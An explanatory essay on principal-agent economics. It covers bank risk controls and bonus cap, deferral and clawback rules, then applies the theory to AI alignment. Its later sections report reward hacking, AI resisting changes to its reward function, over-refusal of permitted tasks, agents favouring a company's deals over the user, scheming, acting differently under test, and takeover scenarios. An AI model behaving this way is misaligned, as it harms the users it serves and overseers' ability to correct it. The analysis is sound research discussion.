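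Monitors with more standing seem to help. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) built an index of risk management for 72 American bank holding companies from 1994 to 2009. Four of its six parts concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank has one, whether the officer is an executive, whether the officer is among the five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two concern the experience and activity of the board's risk committee. Ellul and Yerramilli measured tail risk by the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5 per cent of days in a year, which was 4.7 per cent for the typical bank.

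A bank whose risk management index was one standard deviation higher had 5 to 13 per cent less tail risk the following year, or about 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. Banks with stronger risk management before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher share returns in 2007 and 2008. The larger estimate comes from comparing each bank with itself at other times, so a permanently cautious culture cannot explain it. But a bank that becomes more cautious might both promote its risk officer and cut its risks. Ellul and Yerramilli's further tests suggest that this does not fully explain the result, but they accept that the effects of greater caution and stronger risk management are very hard to separate. The index also covers only head-office arrangements, so it cannot show whether a single unit in London was poorly monitored.

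After the loss, JPMorgan's board required managers to get its risk committee's agreement before hiring or dismissing the chief risk officer, and to consult the committee on the officer's pay. Outside supervision can also benefit shareholders. Bisetti (2019), in *The Value of Regulators as Monitors*, found that an unexpected reduction in the Federal Reserve's supervision of small banks lowered their market value relative to the book value of their equity by 7 per cent, because the banks spent more on monitoring themselves and their managers took more for their own benefit.

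### The hidden costs of control

Monitoring may also make people less willing to do more than they must. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld gave each agent 120 points and let him transfer any number to a principal, who received twice that number. A selfish agent would give nothing. Before the agent chose, the principal could either leave the decision to him or require a minimum transfer.

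With a minimum of 5 points, agents gave an average of about 12 when the principal imposed it and 25 when she did not. With a minimum of 10, they gave about 17.5 and 23. With a minimum of 20, the difference nearly disappeared, because the extra points that selfish agents were forced to give almost offset what the others held back. Many agents said they took control as a sign of distrust. Most principals seem to have expected this reaction, since about seven in ten chose not to impose the minimum of 10.

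Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the two lower-minimum versions four times with 476 students and published the results in 2012. Some agents again gave less when controlled, but the effect was usually too small to outweigh what the principal gained by forcing selfish agents to give something. As a result, control usually did not significantly reduce the average transfer, whereas it had in the original study.

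Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic found in *Legitimacy of Control* (2011) that agents held back less in response to control when the rule did not single them out, or when it protected something the principal already owned. A limit on trading losses applies to every desk and protects the bank's own money, so traders have less reason to resent it than Falk and Kosfeld's agents had to resent a minimum gift.

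## Laws that cap, delay or take back bankers' bonuses

A limit on trading losses restrains a banker without changing what he earns from a successful gamble. After the 2008 crisis, governments also began to regulate pay, mainly with three tools. A cap limits a bonus relative to fixed pay. Deferral makes the banker wait years for part of it. A clawback takes back a bonus that the bank has already paid, and British rules add "malus", the power to cancel one that it still owes. *CP16/24* (2024), a consultation paper from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, lists pay that rewarded short-term profits among the causes of the crisis. Economists still dispute whether chief executives' pay was a cause, but the laws also cover many staff below them.

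### The European cap

The European Union's cap on bankers' bonuses took effect in January 2014. It limits a banker's bonus to 100 per cent of fixed pay, or 200 per cent if shareholders approve, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Legislators wanted to reduce the reward for taking very large risks.

Consider again the manager who receives 10 per cent of profits, bears no losses and prefers an even chance of gaining or losing 30 to a safe gain of 10. Under the cap, his choice depends on his salary:

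| Salary and limit | Largest bonus allowed | Bonus from safe investment | Average bonus from gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary 1.5, limit 100% | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Salary 1.5, limit 200% | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Salary 3, limit 100% | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |

The cap works in the first row because a successful gamble can't pay the manager more than 1.5. He gambles again if shareholders approve the higher limit or the bank doubles his salary. Both are quite likely. Shareholders have little reason to refuse because they may gain from such gambles, and a bank that wants to keep its staff will raise salaries to make up for lost bonuses. Even where the cap works, the manager bears none of the losses.

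Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2023), in *Compensation Regulation in Banking*, found that banks raised fixed pay to compensate executives for the bonus cap. They compared executives whose pay had to change with those whose pay already complied. According to *Study on Europe's top bankers*, a summary from the German research institute IWH, the study covered 130 board members at 45 systemically important institutions, from three years before the decision on the cap to three years after it.

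The researchers found no reduction in the banks' risk-taking, though they call this evidence only suggestive. An earlier version, Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2018), made the stronger claim that many results pointed to an increase in risk. The published conclusion is safer because other reforms and the European debt crisis affected the same banks in the same years, and the researchers could only partly allow for them. Also, the study covered board members rather than traders, whose bonuses had often been much larger than their salaries.

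More executives left after the cap, but the increase came from chief executives at poorly performing banks. Higher fixed pay was enough to keep the vast majority of other executives, including those at successful banks. This gives little support to the warning that a cap would drive away the best people, at least at board level.

Britain opposed the cap from the beginning and challenged it in the EU's highest court, but dropped the case in 2014 when it looked likely to lose. After leaving the EU, it abolished the cap on 31 October 2023. The PRA reasoned that the cap did not limit total pay, so it put upward pressure on salaries and allowances. A bank can't easily cut these in a bad year or take them back after misconduct. *PS23/15* (2023), from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's other main financial regulator, also cites the growth of fixed pay.

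One critic of the repeal wanted the regulators to pursue the cap's aims in other ways, such as by banning "role-based allowances", the fixed payments that banks attach to particular jobs. Such a ban would have removed one way of avoiding the cap, but banks could still have raised ordinary salaries.

Several banks have since announced plans to raise bonuses relative to salary, according to the PRA (2025). Total pay for bank chiefs has risen too. Barclays paid C.S. Venkatakrishnan £15 million for 2025, up from £11.6 million, and NatWest's chief executive received £6.6 million, up from £4.9 million. Charlie Nunn of Lloyds received £7.4 million, a rise of 20 per cent. Realtid's *Bankchefernas bonusar skjuter i höjden*, which reports these figures from the *Financial Times*, attributes the increases to higher profits and share prices as well as looser rules. NatWest's pre-tax profit rose by 25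 per cent that year, and Lloyds's shares gained more than 50 per cent. The pay figures therefore can't show how much the repeal contributed, and they don't measure changes in the banks' risk-taking.

### Why a longer delay can mean less care

Deferring a bonus is meant to give a bank time to see how a banker's decisions turn out before it pays him in full. Deferral does not make the bonus less convex, and Foster and Young showed that it does not screen out unskilled managers. In the Indian lending experiment, delaying payment weakened the effect of the bonus that rewarded careful decisions and seemed to weaken the effect of the harmful one too.

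Shareholders decide what a banker's contract rewards, and if they wanted risk before a law delayed bonuses, they will still want it afterwards. The usual argument for deferral, that a banker who has to wait for his money will think further ahead, assumes that the rest of his contract stays the same. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) models how shareholders would rewrite the contract and concludes that a sufficiently long compulsory delay always leads the banker to take less care.

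In one model, a manager decides once, at the start, how carefully to manage the bank's risks. Being careful takes effort and makes the bank less likely to fail at any later date. Shareholders can't observe his care, only whether the bank is still in business, so they pay him a bonus if it survives until a date they choose. Survival to a later date is stronger evidence that he was careful. But he is impatient, so a later bonus has to be larger to be worth the same to him.

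Shareholders also want bankers to take too little care, because lenders who expect a government rescue charge even a risky bank low interest rates. Some of the benefit of greater care would therefore go to taxpayers.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how a delay can backfire. Suppose a careful manager's bank has a 2 per cent chance of failing each year and a careless manager's has a 6 per cent chance. Being careful costs the manager the equivalent of £300,000. He values £1 due in a year's time at 80p, while shareholders, who are patient, value it at £1. If he has no better job offer, the smallest bonus in year T that makes him careful is, in millions of pounds,

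bonus = 0.3 / [0.8ᵀ × (0.98ᵀ − 0.94ᵀ)]

The first term in the brackets is what £1 in year T is worth to him now. The second is how much his care improves his chance of receiving it.

| Bonus paid after | Chance of survival if careful | Chance of survival if careless | Bonus needed | Average cost to shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 98.0% | 94.0% | £9.4m | £9.2m |
| 4 years | 92.2% | 78.1% | £5.2m | £4.8m |
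| 8 years | 85.1% | 61.0% | £7.4m | £6.3m |

Without a legal requirement, shareholders would delay the bonus by four years, the whole number of years that costs them least. If the delay is shorter, they have to offer a very large bonus because the bank's survival is poor evidence that the manager took care. A longer delay gives better evidence, but the manager's impatience raises the cost by more than that evidence lowers it.

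Now suppose the law requires an eight-year delay, which raises the cost of a bonus that keeps the manager careful from £4.8 million to £6.3 million. If the manager's care is worth £5.5 million to shareholders, they drop the bonus, the manager stops being careful, and the bank's yearly chance of failure triples. Shareholders would drop the bonus even if care were worth £20 million to them and taxpayers together.

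The full model allows for any level of care, and Hoffmann and colleagues compare the legally required delay to a tax on each level. A long delay taxes high levels of care most heavily, because they require the largest bonuses, which cost the most to postpone. A cap on bonuses would also make high levels of care harder to reward, so Hoffmann and colleagues suggest limiting guaranteed pay instead.

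### When a moderate delay helps

A moderate delay reliably increases care if other employers are competing for the manager. Their offers determine how much his pay package must be worth, so the bank can't offer him less. It can get more care from a package of the same value only by paying him later, when the bank's survival is better evidence that he was careful.

Suppose such a bank would pay the bonus after three years to get moderate care and after five years to get greater care. A legal minimum of four years would make moderate care more expensive but not greater care, which gives shareholders a reason to choose greater care. A minimum of ten years would make both more expensive, especially greater care, because it requires a larger bonus.

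Without competing offers, even a short compulsory delay can increase or reduce care. The result depends on how quickly survival reveals whether the manager was careful, which a regulator would find hard to estimate. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that if banks respond to a deferral rule by raising fixed pay, regulators can take this as a sign that the required delay may be too long.

Deferral also doesn't remove the underlying cause, which is that shareholders benefit from cheap loans to a risky bank. A rule that makes shareholders provide more of the bank's funding reduces that benefit directly. In the model, the less of their own money they have to provide, the longer a regulator must delay bonuses. Below a certain level of shareholder funding, deferral alone can't achieve the best result.

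The model's conclusions depend heavily on the assumption that the bonus rewards the manager for being careful. Many real bonuses reward profits or sales, and weakening them may do some good. Hoffmann and colleagues also assume that shareholders get the contract they want. If directors were overpaying executives at shareholders' expense, a compulsory delay might benefit shareholders as well as taxpayers. The model is therefore more useful as a warning against long delays than for choosing the right length.

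### Taking bonuses back

Regulators want clawbacks and malus to penalize bankers whose mistakes come to light late. Hoffmann and colleagues find that, in their model, a legal requirement to cancel bonuses when a bank fails has no effect beyond that of deferral. Shareholders who have to wait eight years before paying a bonus will make it conditional on the bank surviving that long anyway, because they can use the extra evidence at no additional cost.

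But the bank can move some of the manager's pay from his bonus to his salary, which the rule does not cover. Extending the rule to salaries would prevent this, and British regulators considered doing so around 2015. In the model, deferral could then work even at banks whose shareholders strongly prefer risk. But the extension would put a banker's salary at risk for years, and the regulator would still have to choose the right delay.

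A legal requirement may matter more in practice than in the model, where the only bad outcome is the bank failing. Most misconduct does not destroy a bank, so directors have to decide whether it is serious enough to justify taking a colleague's money, and they may prefer to avoid the argument. Wells Fargo and JPMorgan used their own powers to cancel or take back pay, but only after the sales scandal and the London Whale loss had become public.

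There is little evidence on how often banks use these powers. JD Supra's *UK Regulators Propose Shake-up to Bank Remuneration Rules* reports that, before the 2024 consultation, the PRA had seen too few cases in which banks cut the pay of everyone responsible, including senior managers, after something went wrong. British banks must now consider such cuts for accountable managers at more senior levels. The PRA declined to specify how serious a failure must be, so banks still largely decide whether to make the cuts.

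Cancelling an unpaid bonus is much easier than recovering one that has already been paid, since the banker may have spent the money or left the firm. In Britain, a bank can try to claw back a bonus for seven to ten years, but how much it can withhold in the first place depends on the length of the deferral period.

### Britain's cut from eight years to four

In October 2025, Britain halved the time its most senior bankers could have to wait for their full bonus. They had waited up to seven years for the last payment, then up to another year before they could sell any shares it included. The PRA's *PS21/25* (2025) sets a minimum of four years for all staff under the deferral rules. The regulators had proposed five years for senior managers but shortened this to four after hearing from the industry.

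They also reduced the share of a large bonus that a bank must defer. The rate is now 40 per cent on the first £660,000 and 60 per cent on the rest, whereas the 60 per cent rate used to apply to the whole of a large bonus. For a senior manager with a bonus of £1 million, the minimum requirements changed as follows:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Bank can award immediately | £400,000 | £532,000 |
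| Bank must defer | £600,000 | £468,000 |
| First deferred payment | Year 3 | Year 1 |
| Last deferred payment | Year 7 | Year 4 |

The case for deferring bonuses rests on how slowly losses and misconduct emerge. The PRA found that 70 per cent of bad results came to light within four years of the decision, but less than half within three. It used these figures to reject one consultation respondent's request for a three-year minimum deferral period.

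The figures also show a weakness in the new rule. If the bank pays the deferred £468,000 in equal yearly instalments, the manager will have received £883,000 of his £1 million by the end of the third year. Only £117,000 will be left to cancel, although more than half of the bad results will still be unknown. Problems may also emerge more slowly than the analysis suggests, because it could count only those already discovered.

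The regulators accept that more problems may emerge after the deferral period ends, but they think other rules deal with this adequately. They expect banks to stop paying deferred bonuses to anyone under investigation, and banks may cut a bonus from a year other than the one in which the misconduct occurred. At least half of a bonus must still be in shares or similar instruments, and banks may choose longer delays. They may also apply the shorter delays to unpaid bonuses from earlier years, so a banker who took a decision in 2022 expecting to wait until 2030 for his full bonus may get it sooner.

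Banks argued that long delays made London less attractive to staff and pushed up fixed pay. A banker who heavily discounts money due in seven years will ask for a higher salary instead, which raises costs the bank can't cut in a downturn. The PRA expects shorter delays to help reverse the shift towards fixed pay. That shift is the warning sign Hoffmann and colleagues describe, but the bonus cap raised fixed pay in the same period, so it is hard to tell how much deferral contributed.

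The evidence that bankers left because of the rules is weaker. In its consultation, the PRA said only that the rules' complexity had "potentially" reduced Britain's ability to attract and retain talent. The regulators also had a legal reason to give weight to this argument, because a 2023 law requires them to support Britain's competitiveness and growth where they can.

Competition for staff is a stronger argument against deferring bonuses for eight years than against deferring them for four. In the model by Hoffmann and colleagues, a moderate delay works most reliably when bankers have good offers elsewhere. Traders in particular have such offers, because they can move to hedge funds that the rules don't cover.

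### Switzerland and the United States

Switzerland is tightening its rules after the collapse of Credit Suisse, which its rival UBS took over in an emergency deal in March 2023. Between 2010 and 2022, Credit Suisse awarded 39.8 billion Swiss francs in bonuses while making cumulative losses of 33.7 billion, according to *Änderung des Bankengesetzes* (2026), the Swiss finance ministry's report on its proposed law. Bonuses therefore depended only weakly on the bank's overall results. The comparison does not prove that bonuses caused the losses, since a struggling bank may also pay them to stop staff from leaving.

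Mondaq reports that the Swiss regulator, FINMA, had tried to influence the bank's pay policy, but its powers were not binding enough to stop the bonuses. Switzerland had no general law on how banks should design bonuses, only minimum standards in a FINMA circular.

On 12 August 2026 the Swiss government proposed compulsory bonus deferral and clawbacks for the most senior or highly paid managers at systemically important banks (Swiss Federal Council, *Too-big-to-fail regulations*, 2026). Banks might have to hold back 40 to 60 per cent of a bonus for up to five years, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Bankers Face Mandatory Bonus Deferral Under Reform Plan*. Earlier that year, parliament had rejected a complete ban on bankers' bonuses.

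UBS's practice already comes close to the proposal. Members of its executive board can lose up to 80 per cent of their bonuses for up to five years, and the relevant managing directors wait an average of 3.8 years. The law would therefore change less at UBS than the headline figures suggest. It would mainly stop a bank from abandoning such terms and give FINMA firmer powers to intervene.

Swiss banks object to the wider reform package, which would also give FINMA new powers to impose fines and intervene early. The Swiss Bankers Association's *The SBA supports targeted reforms but firmly rejects FINMA as a ‘super-authority’* (2026) argues that a crisis at one bank does not justify stricter rules for all the others, especially while rival financial centres are loosening theirs. The pay proposal partly meets this objection, because deferral and clawbacks would apply only to systemically important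 banks. The consultation closed on 19 November 2026. The government plans to send a bill to parliament in 2027, and the law could not take effect before early 2029, according to the law firm CMS.

In 2010, the US Congress ordered regulators to write pay rules, but they have never finished them. Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main law passed in response to the crisis, required six federal agencies to jointly prohibit incentive pay that encourages inappropriate risks at financial firms with at least $1 billion in assets. The agencies proposed rules in 2011 and again in 2016. The second version would have made the largest firms defer at least 60 per cent of senior executives' yearly incentive pay for four years, and allowed clawbacks for seven years after payment.

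Some of the agencies revived the 2016 text in 2024, but the Federal Reserve did not join them. The law requires all six to act together, so any one can hold up the rest. Whether an American bank defers a bonus, or takes one back after a risky bet fails, still depends mainly on its own contracts.

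## Comparing AI systems with hired agents

Deferring a banker's bonus can make him more careful only because he wants the money. An AI system has no salary to lose, but it also carries out tasks for other people. Its designers, like anyone who drafts a manager's contract, have to state in advance what they want, and they always leave something out.

Designers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system tries different actions, a formula called a reward function scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the reward function to an incomplete contract. In one of the paper's examples, OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points. The system learned to circle around a group of targets that gave points, and never finished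 the race.

In reward hacking, an AI system scores well on its training or task measure without doing what its designers meant the measure to capture. The European loan officers who re-entered customers' debts until the application passed did something similar, but they knew the bank wanted honest figures, whereas an AI system can hack its reward without knowing what its designers intended.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that these gaps are routine and largely unavoidable. AI designers, like people who draft contracts, miss some situations and skip others to save effort. They also want some things that no known training method can teach, just as a contract might require things that no court could verify. Designers and drafters may also leave a gap deliberately because they expect to know more later.

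### How people fill the gaps

Suppose a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and one day there is a vase in its path. Its reward function covers only boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A person hired to carry the boxes would walk around the vase, although her contract doesn't mention vases either. Law and shared norms add unwritten terms to her contract, so she expects to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed if she breaks the vase.

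A designer could penalise the robot for breaking vases, or for changing its surroundings at all, but the right penalty depends on the situation and the community. If the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, breaking the vase is acceptable, unless it is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose building systems that can predict what a particular community would condemn and penalise those acts when choosing what to do.

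The finance cases suggest that predicting what people will object to may be easier than giving their objections the right weight. Wells Fargo's bankers surely knew that customers would object to accounts they had not agreed to, but the sales goals mattered more to them. An AI system's designer would also have to decide how heavily disapproval should count against completing the task, and could get that wrong.

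### Results that carry over

When a contract can't cover everything, economists often recommend giving ownership to the party whose unwritten decisions matter most. In some cases, the best solution is to sell the firm to the agent. For an AI system, this would mean rewarding it for the final results people care about as well as for the immediate task. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system that labels photographs for a social network might also be rewarded for the network's size, its advertising revenue and the absence of bad publicity. These measures are still imperfect. Bear Stearns's executives owned a great deal of their firm, but its share price did not deter them from the risks they were taking.

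Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish between having the right to decide and having the information to decide well. A subordinate who expects a well-informed boss to overrule him has less reason to investigate, so the boss may get better work by staying uninformed. But staying uninformed is a poor way to control risk. In 2012, for example, JPMorgan's senior managers knew too little about the London trades. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield infer that an advanced AI system's behaviour may depend on what its overseers know, as well as on how often they step in. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, examine a related trade-off. An AI system's choices may be closer to what the principal wants, but an employee who no longer makes the decision has less reason to study the options.

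In Michael Spence's model of the job market, education signals ability because able people find it easier to obtain. Human intervention should similarly interfere less with a well-aligned system's goals than with a badly aligned one's, so willingness to ask for human input might indicate that a system is aligned. But a badly aligned system could ask only about decisions on which it already agreed with its overseers, much as Foster and Young's unskilled manager reproduces a skilled manager's returns.

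Contracts also affect the cost of changing them later, because a party who is doing well under the old terms will want compensation for accepting new ones. An AI system that can resist changes to its reward function might have to be "bought out" in the same way. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call their points about oversight, signals and buyouts speculative because these points apply only to systems that can act strategically to protect their original reward.

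### A measure that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turn the argument about incomplete rewards into a mathematical model that resembles the multitask problem. Their assumptions are:

- a person values several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better for her;
- resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can increase only if another decreases;
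- the reward function covers only some of the attributes;
- the system keeps increasing its reward as far as it can.

If the system settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the reward function will be at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a rewarded attribute.

Consider a website whose owner values advertising revenue, R, and its users' well-being, W, equally. More advertising lowers well-being at an increasing rate, so the highest well-being compatible with a given revenue is

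W = 10 − R²/10

In an example with invented numbers, a site starts with revenue of 2, and its owner trains a system to maximise revenue because well-being is hard to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a similar example with four attributes.

| Revenue | Well-being | Total value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | −30 | −10 |

The system helps at first, but its reward keeps rising past a revenue of 5, where the owner would like it to stop. If well-being can't fall below zero, the system stops at a revenue of 10 and leaves her worse off than when she started. If well-being can fall to −30, it continues to the last row.

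How much harm the system does therefore depends on how far the missing attribute can fall. If a law kept well-being at 8 or above, revenue would stop at about 4.5 and the owner would gain. Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem, the loss can exceed any given amount when at least one missing attribute can fall far enough and pushing the world too far in any direction eventually becomes impossible or undesirable.

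The builder who neglects care when he gets a bonus for speed is in much the same position as this system, but the remedies differ. A person works less hard for a smaller bonus because effort is a burden to him. The system in the model has no such burden, so cutting its reward to a tenth changes nothing, because whatever maximises R also maximises R/10. Reducing one reward helps only if the reward function contains another term to weigh against it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a self-driving car, whose designers might reward speed less so that a rough measure of courtesy to other drivers has more effect. Designers also cannot copy the builder's flat wage, because a constant reward gives the system nothing to learn from.

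Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two other remedies. One is to make the system leave the missing attributes unchanged, which is difficult when nobody has a full list of them. The other is to revise the reward function regularly. In the example, the owner could reward revenue until it reached 5 and then switch the system off. This works if the system doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for her to react, and doesn't interfere with her revisions. She also has to be able to observe well-being, and managers often control the information their principals rely on.

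The theorem describes a system that maximizes its measure without limit, but a real system may stop much sooner. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing that an incomplete reward can cause harm than for estimating how much harm a particular system will cause.

### Do losses grow with the agent's ability?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has described how such failures could add up across society. Machine learning makes it easier to pursue goals that people can measure quickly, such as higher profits or fewer complaints. Companies would increasingly raise profits by manipulating customers, and police forces would reduce complaints by creating a false sense of security. People would gradually lose control over society's direction. Some systems might also come to seek influence for its own sake and eventually take control suddenly.

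The economist Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, replied that this does not fit what economists know about agency. He thinks losses usually grow roughly in proportion to the value of the activity, so if AI systems made an activity twice as valuable, people would lose about twice as much through delegation and still come out ahead. Research has found that agency problems worsen when information is hidden or results are noisy, but not simply because the agent is cleverer. Economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still predict modest losses. He argues that a child monarch would not obviously do better with less capable advisers.

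The dispute is partly about agency rent, which is what an agent earns beyond what would compensate him for taking the job and doing it well. Suppose hard work costs an agent 10 and raises the chance of success from one third to two thirds. To induce hard work, the owner must offer at least 30 for success, because an extra one-third chance of 30 is worth 10. The agent then expects to earn 20 for work that costs him 10, so his rent is 10. The owner could recover this rent by charging the agent 10 for the job, but only if the agent had the money.

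Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, asked Christiano whether his scenario required unusually large rents. He said it did not. In his view, ordinary rents would make AI systems collectively richer, and people might become richer too, but people would have a smaller share of influence over the future. People would be worse off in absolute terms only if a conflict followed. Carlier and Davidson point out that principal-agent models can estimate how much an agent gains from a job, but not what the agent later does with those gains. Hanson's objection is therefore weaker against this version of the scenario, though they consider Hanson's original reading reasonable.

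Whether AI systems would earn rents at all is also uncertain. Wei Dai commented on Carlier and Davidson's review that competition between agents could eliminate rents, and Carlier and Davidson changed their claim from agents "will" get some rents to AI agents "could". Copying an AI system is much cheaper than training another employee, which should strengthen competition, but more complex work is harder to monitor, which tends to raise rents. If a company owns the system, the company may collect most of any rents.

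Hanson's strongest evidence is that models with perfectly rational agents predict modest losses. But nearly all of these models also assume a fully rational principal who knows every action the agent could take. Since she can always decline to delegate, she can't expect to lose by delegating. Carlier and Davidson searched extensively and found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. The economist Daniel Garrett told them it would be easy to write a model in which the principal rewards lower carbon emissions, unaware that the agent can achieve this through a chemical reaction that kills everyone. Economists have little reason to publish such a model, because the conclusion follows immediately from the assumption.

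Hanson answered that real principals are often unaware of what their agents can do, so economists would have had good reason to model this unawareness if it caused many agency problems. He also denied that he saw the literature as strong evidence against large rents. He had said only that people who expect AI to be radically different should have to make the case.

The hedge fund figures partly support both sides. The funds in Ben-David and colleagues' sample had lost money overall by the end of 2008, so principals can end up worse off by delegating. But the most profitable funds took a smaller share of their profits in fees, so there is no sign here that abler managers cost their clients more. None of these managers was as far ahead of the clients in ability as the AI systems in Christiano's scenario might be.

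Stuart Armstrong argues in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* that Hanson's conclusion depends on institutions or rivals being able to stop abuses. Most principal-agent models assume that somebody enforces the contract. Carlier and Davidson think this assumption is reasonable for systems about as capable as people. They argue that if contracts with AI systems proved unenforceable, people would promptly notice and stop using them. The Wells Fargo case gives reason to doubt that this would happen promptly, since the bank kept its sales goals for 14 years after its own investigators found the first large fraud.

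Economic theory therefore gives little support to predictions of catastrophe, but it is not very reassuring either, because economists have rarely studied principals who understand much less than their agents.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The standard model of pay assumes that the agent dislikes effort, but Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that designers can in principle build AI agents that don't shirk. If an agent doesn't mind effort, c is zero in the formula for effort, e = b/c, and any positive reward produces unlimited effort. The strength of the reward then hardly matters, and the difficulty is choosing what to reward.

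An AI system also has no wage and no other job to leave for. Carlier and Davidson suggest that computing power could replace the wage in economic models, but this would work only if the system valued it. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning against building systems that care about their own resources, because this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail through lack of competence. A bonus would not stop a customer service agent from misstating a company's policy in an unfamiliar situation.

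*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that an AI system has no inherent values, so any conflict with its principal comes from an incomplete or incorrect objective. But designers don't write a modern system's aims directly. They adjust the system until it behaves well in training, and several different aims could produce the same good behaviour. Hadfield and Koh mention a language model that, after further training to write insecure code, suggested hiring an assassin to solve a marital problem. In this respect, training is more like choosing an agent to hire than deciding how to pay one, because the developer faces adverse selection and can't be sure what type of agent it has produced.

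Developers have one advantage over employers: they can examine a system's internal workings and test it repeatedly under controlled conditions. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, doubt that this removes the hidden information. A developer can read every number inside a model without knowing what the numbers do together, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. A model may also behave differently if it detects a test. But developers can still see more of a model's workings than investors can see of a fund manager's thinking, so the information gap could eventually be narrower than in finance.

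Copies of an AI system tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a bank has 100 loan officers, each with a 1 per cent chance of misjudging a new kind of loan. If their mistakes are independent, the bank should expect about one officer to get it wrong. If it instead uses 100 copies of one system with the same error rate, and all respond identically, there is a 99 per cent chance that none gets it wrong and a 1 per cent chance that all do. The average number of mistakes is the same, but the bank now risks them all happening at once, and that risk may not show up in years of results. Using another copy to check the first would not help much, because it would probably miss the same mistake.

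Hadfield and Koh cite the 2010 "flash crash", which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Automated trading probably made it worse, but the parallel is loose because the automated traders' main weakness was that they could absorb only a limited amount of selling.

### AI agents that delegate to each other

In many AI products, a supervising AI agent now delegates parts of a task to other AI agents and combines their answers. Each of these agents sees documents and search results that the supervisor doesn't, and checking everything would remove much of the benefit of delegating. Rauba and colleagues argue that developers should therefore treat such systems as principal-agent problems, especially since some models have pursued their own aims in tests.

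AI safety researchers call it scheming when a system covertly pursues aims that its principal doesn't share. Rauba and colleagues think economics already has names for the main forms of scheming. They classify secretly working against the principal during a task as moral hazard, and behaving well until trusted, then misusing that trust, as adverse selection. In economics, the hiring contract separates the two. They concede that the distinction is less clear for AI systems because it is uncertain what would count as a contract, and suggest using the system's public release as the dividing point.

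They recommend mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies which rules lead self-interested agents to a desired result. A mechanism has one rule that limits the possible outcomes and another that assigns payments or penalties. Limits are easy to apply to AI agents, since a developer can deny an agent access to a bank account whatever its aims. Payments are harder to apply because the developer must know what the agent values, and a scheming system hides this.

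Hadfield and Koh report that learning systems cooperated better when they could make formal contracts with each other. Companies also depend on informal agreements, which people keep because they value the relationship and share an understanding of what is fair. AI agents might need record-keeping, or some form of money, to support similar agreements.

### Several principals and the duty of loyalty

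The user of an AI agent is rarely its only principal. One company may develop the underlying model, and another may build a product on it and set its instructions. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a user who asks an AI agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and chooses the $450 offer because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The agent has followed the user's instruction, and the user may never learn about the cheaper offer.

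In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers that influence an agent without the user's knowledge. They expect advertisers to move money from websites to AI agents as people do less of their own browsing. This problem doesn't require an AI system with aims of its own. The self-interested party is the company, which responds to money, so ordinary principal-agent theory applies well.

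Fiduciary duty is a long-standing legal remedy for such conflicts. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must act loyally for the person he represents and may not secretly profit from the role. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Designing Loyalty* proposes imposing this duty on the companies that develop and deploy AI agents, especially where the stakes are high. This is more practical than imposing it on the software, because a court can fine a company.

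Kolt applies the same body of law to an instruction such as "make $1 million on a retail web platform" from an investment of $100,000. The instruction doesn't say which customers the AI agent may target or how it may sell to them. A human agent would have to infer what the principal reasonably wanted, and sometimes ask, but asking too often defeats the purpose of delegating. When Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* tested an AI agent on 47 scenarios based on fiduciary duties, the agent sometimes treated its authority as uncertain and refused tasks it had permission to do.

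Legal scholars disagree about how far agency law can extend to AI agents. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that the law assumes one principal and one agent, whereas trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what an AI agent does. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, agrees that current law lacks adequate tools for handling these multiple influences, but would adapt the law rather than abandon it.

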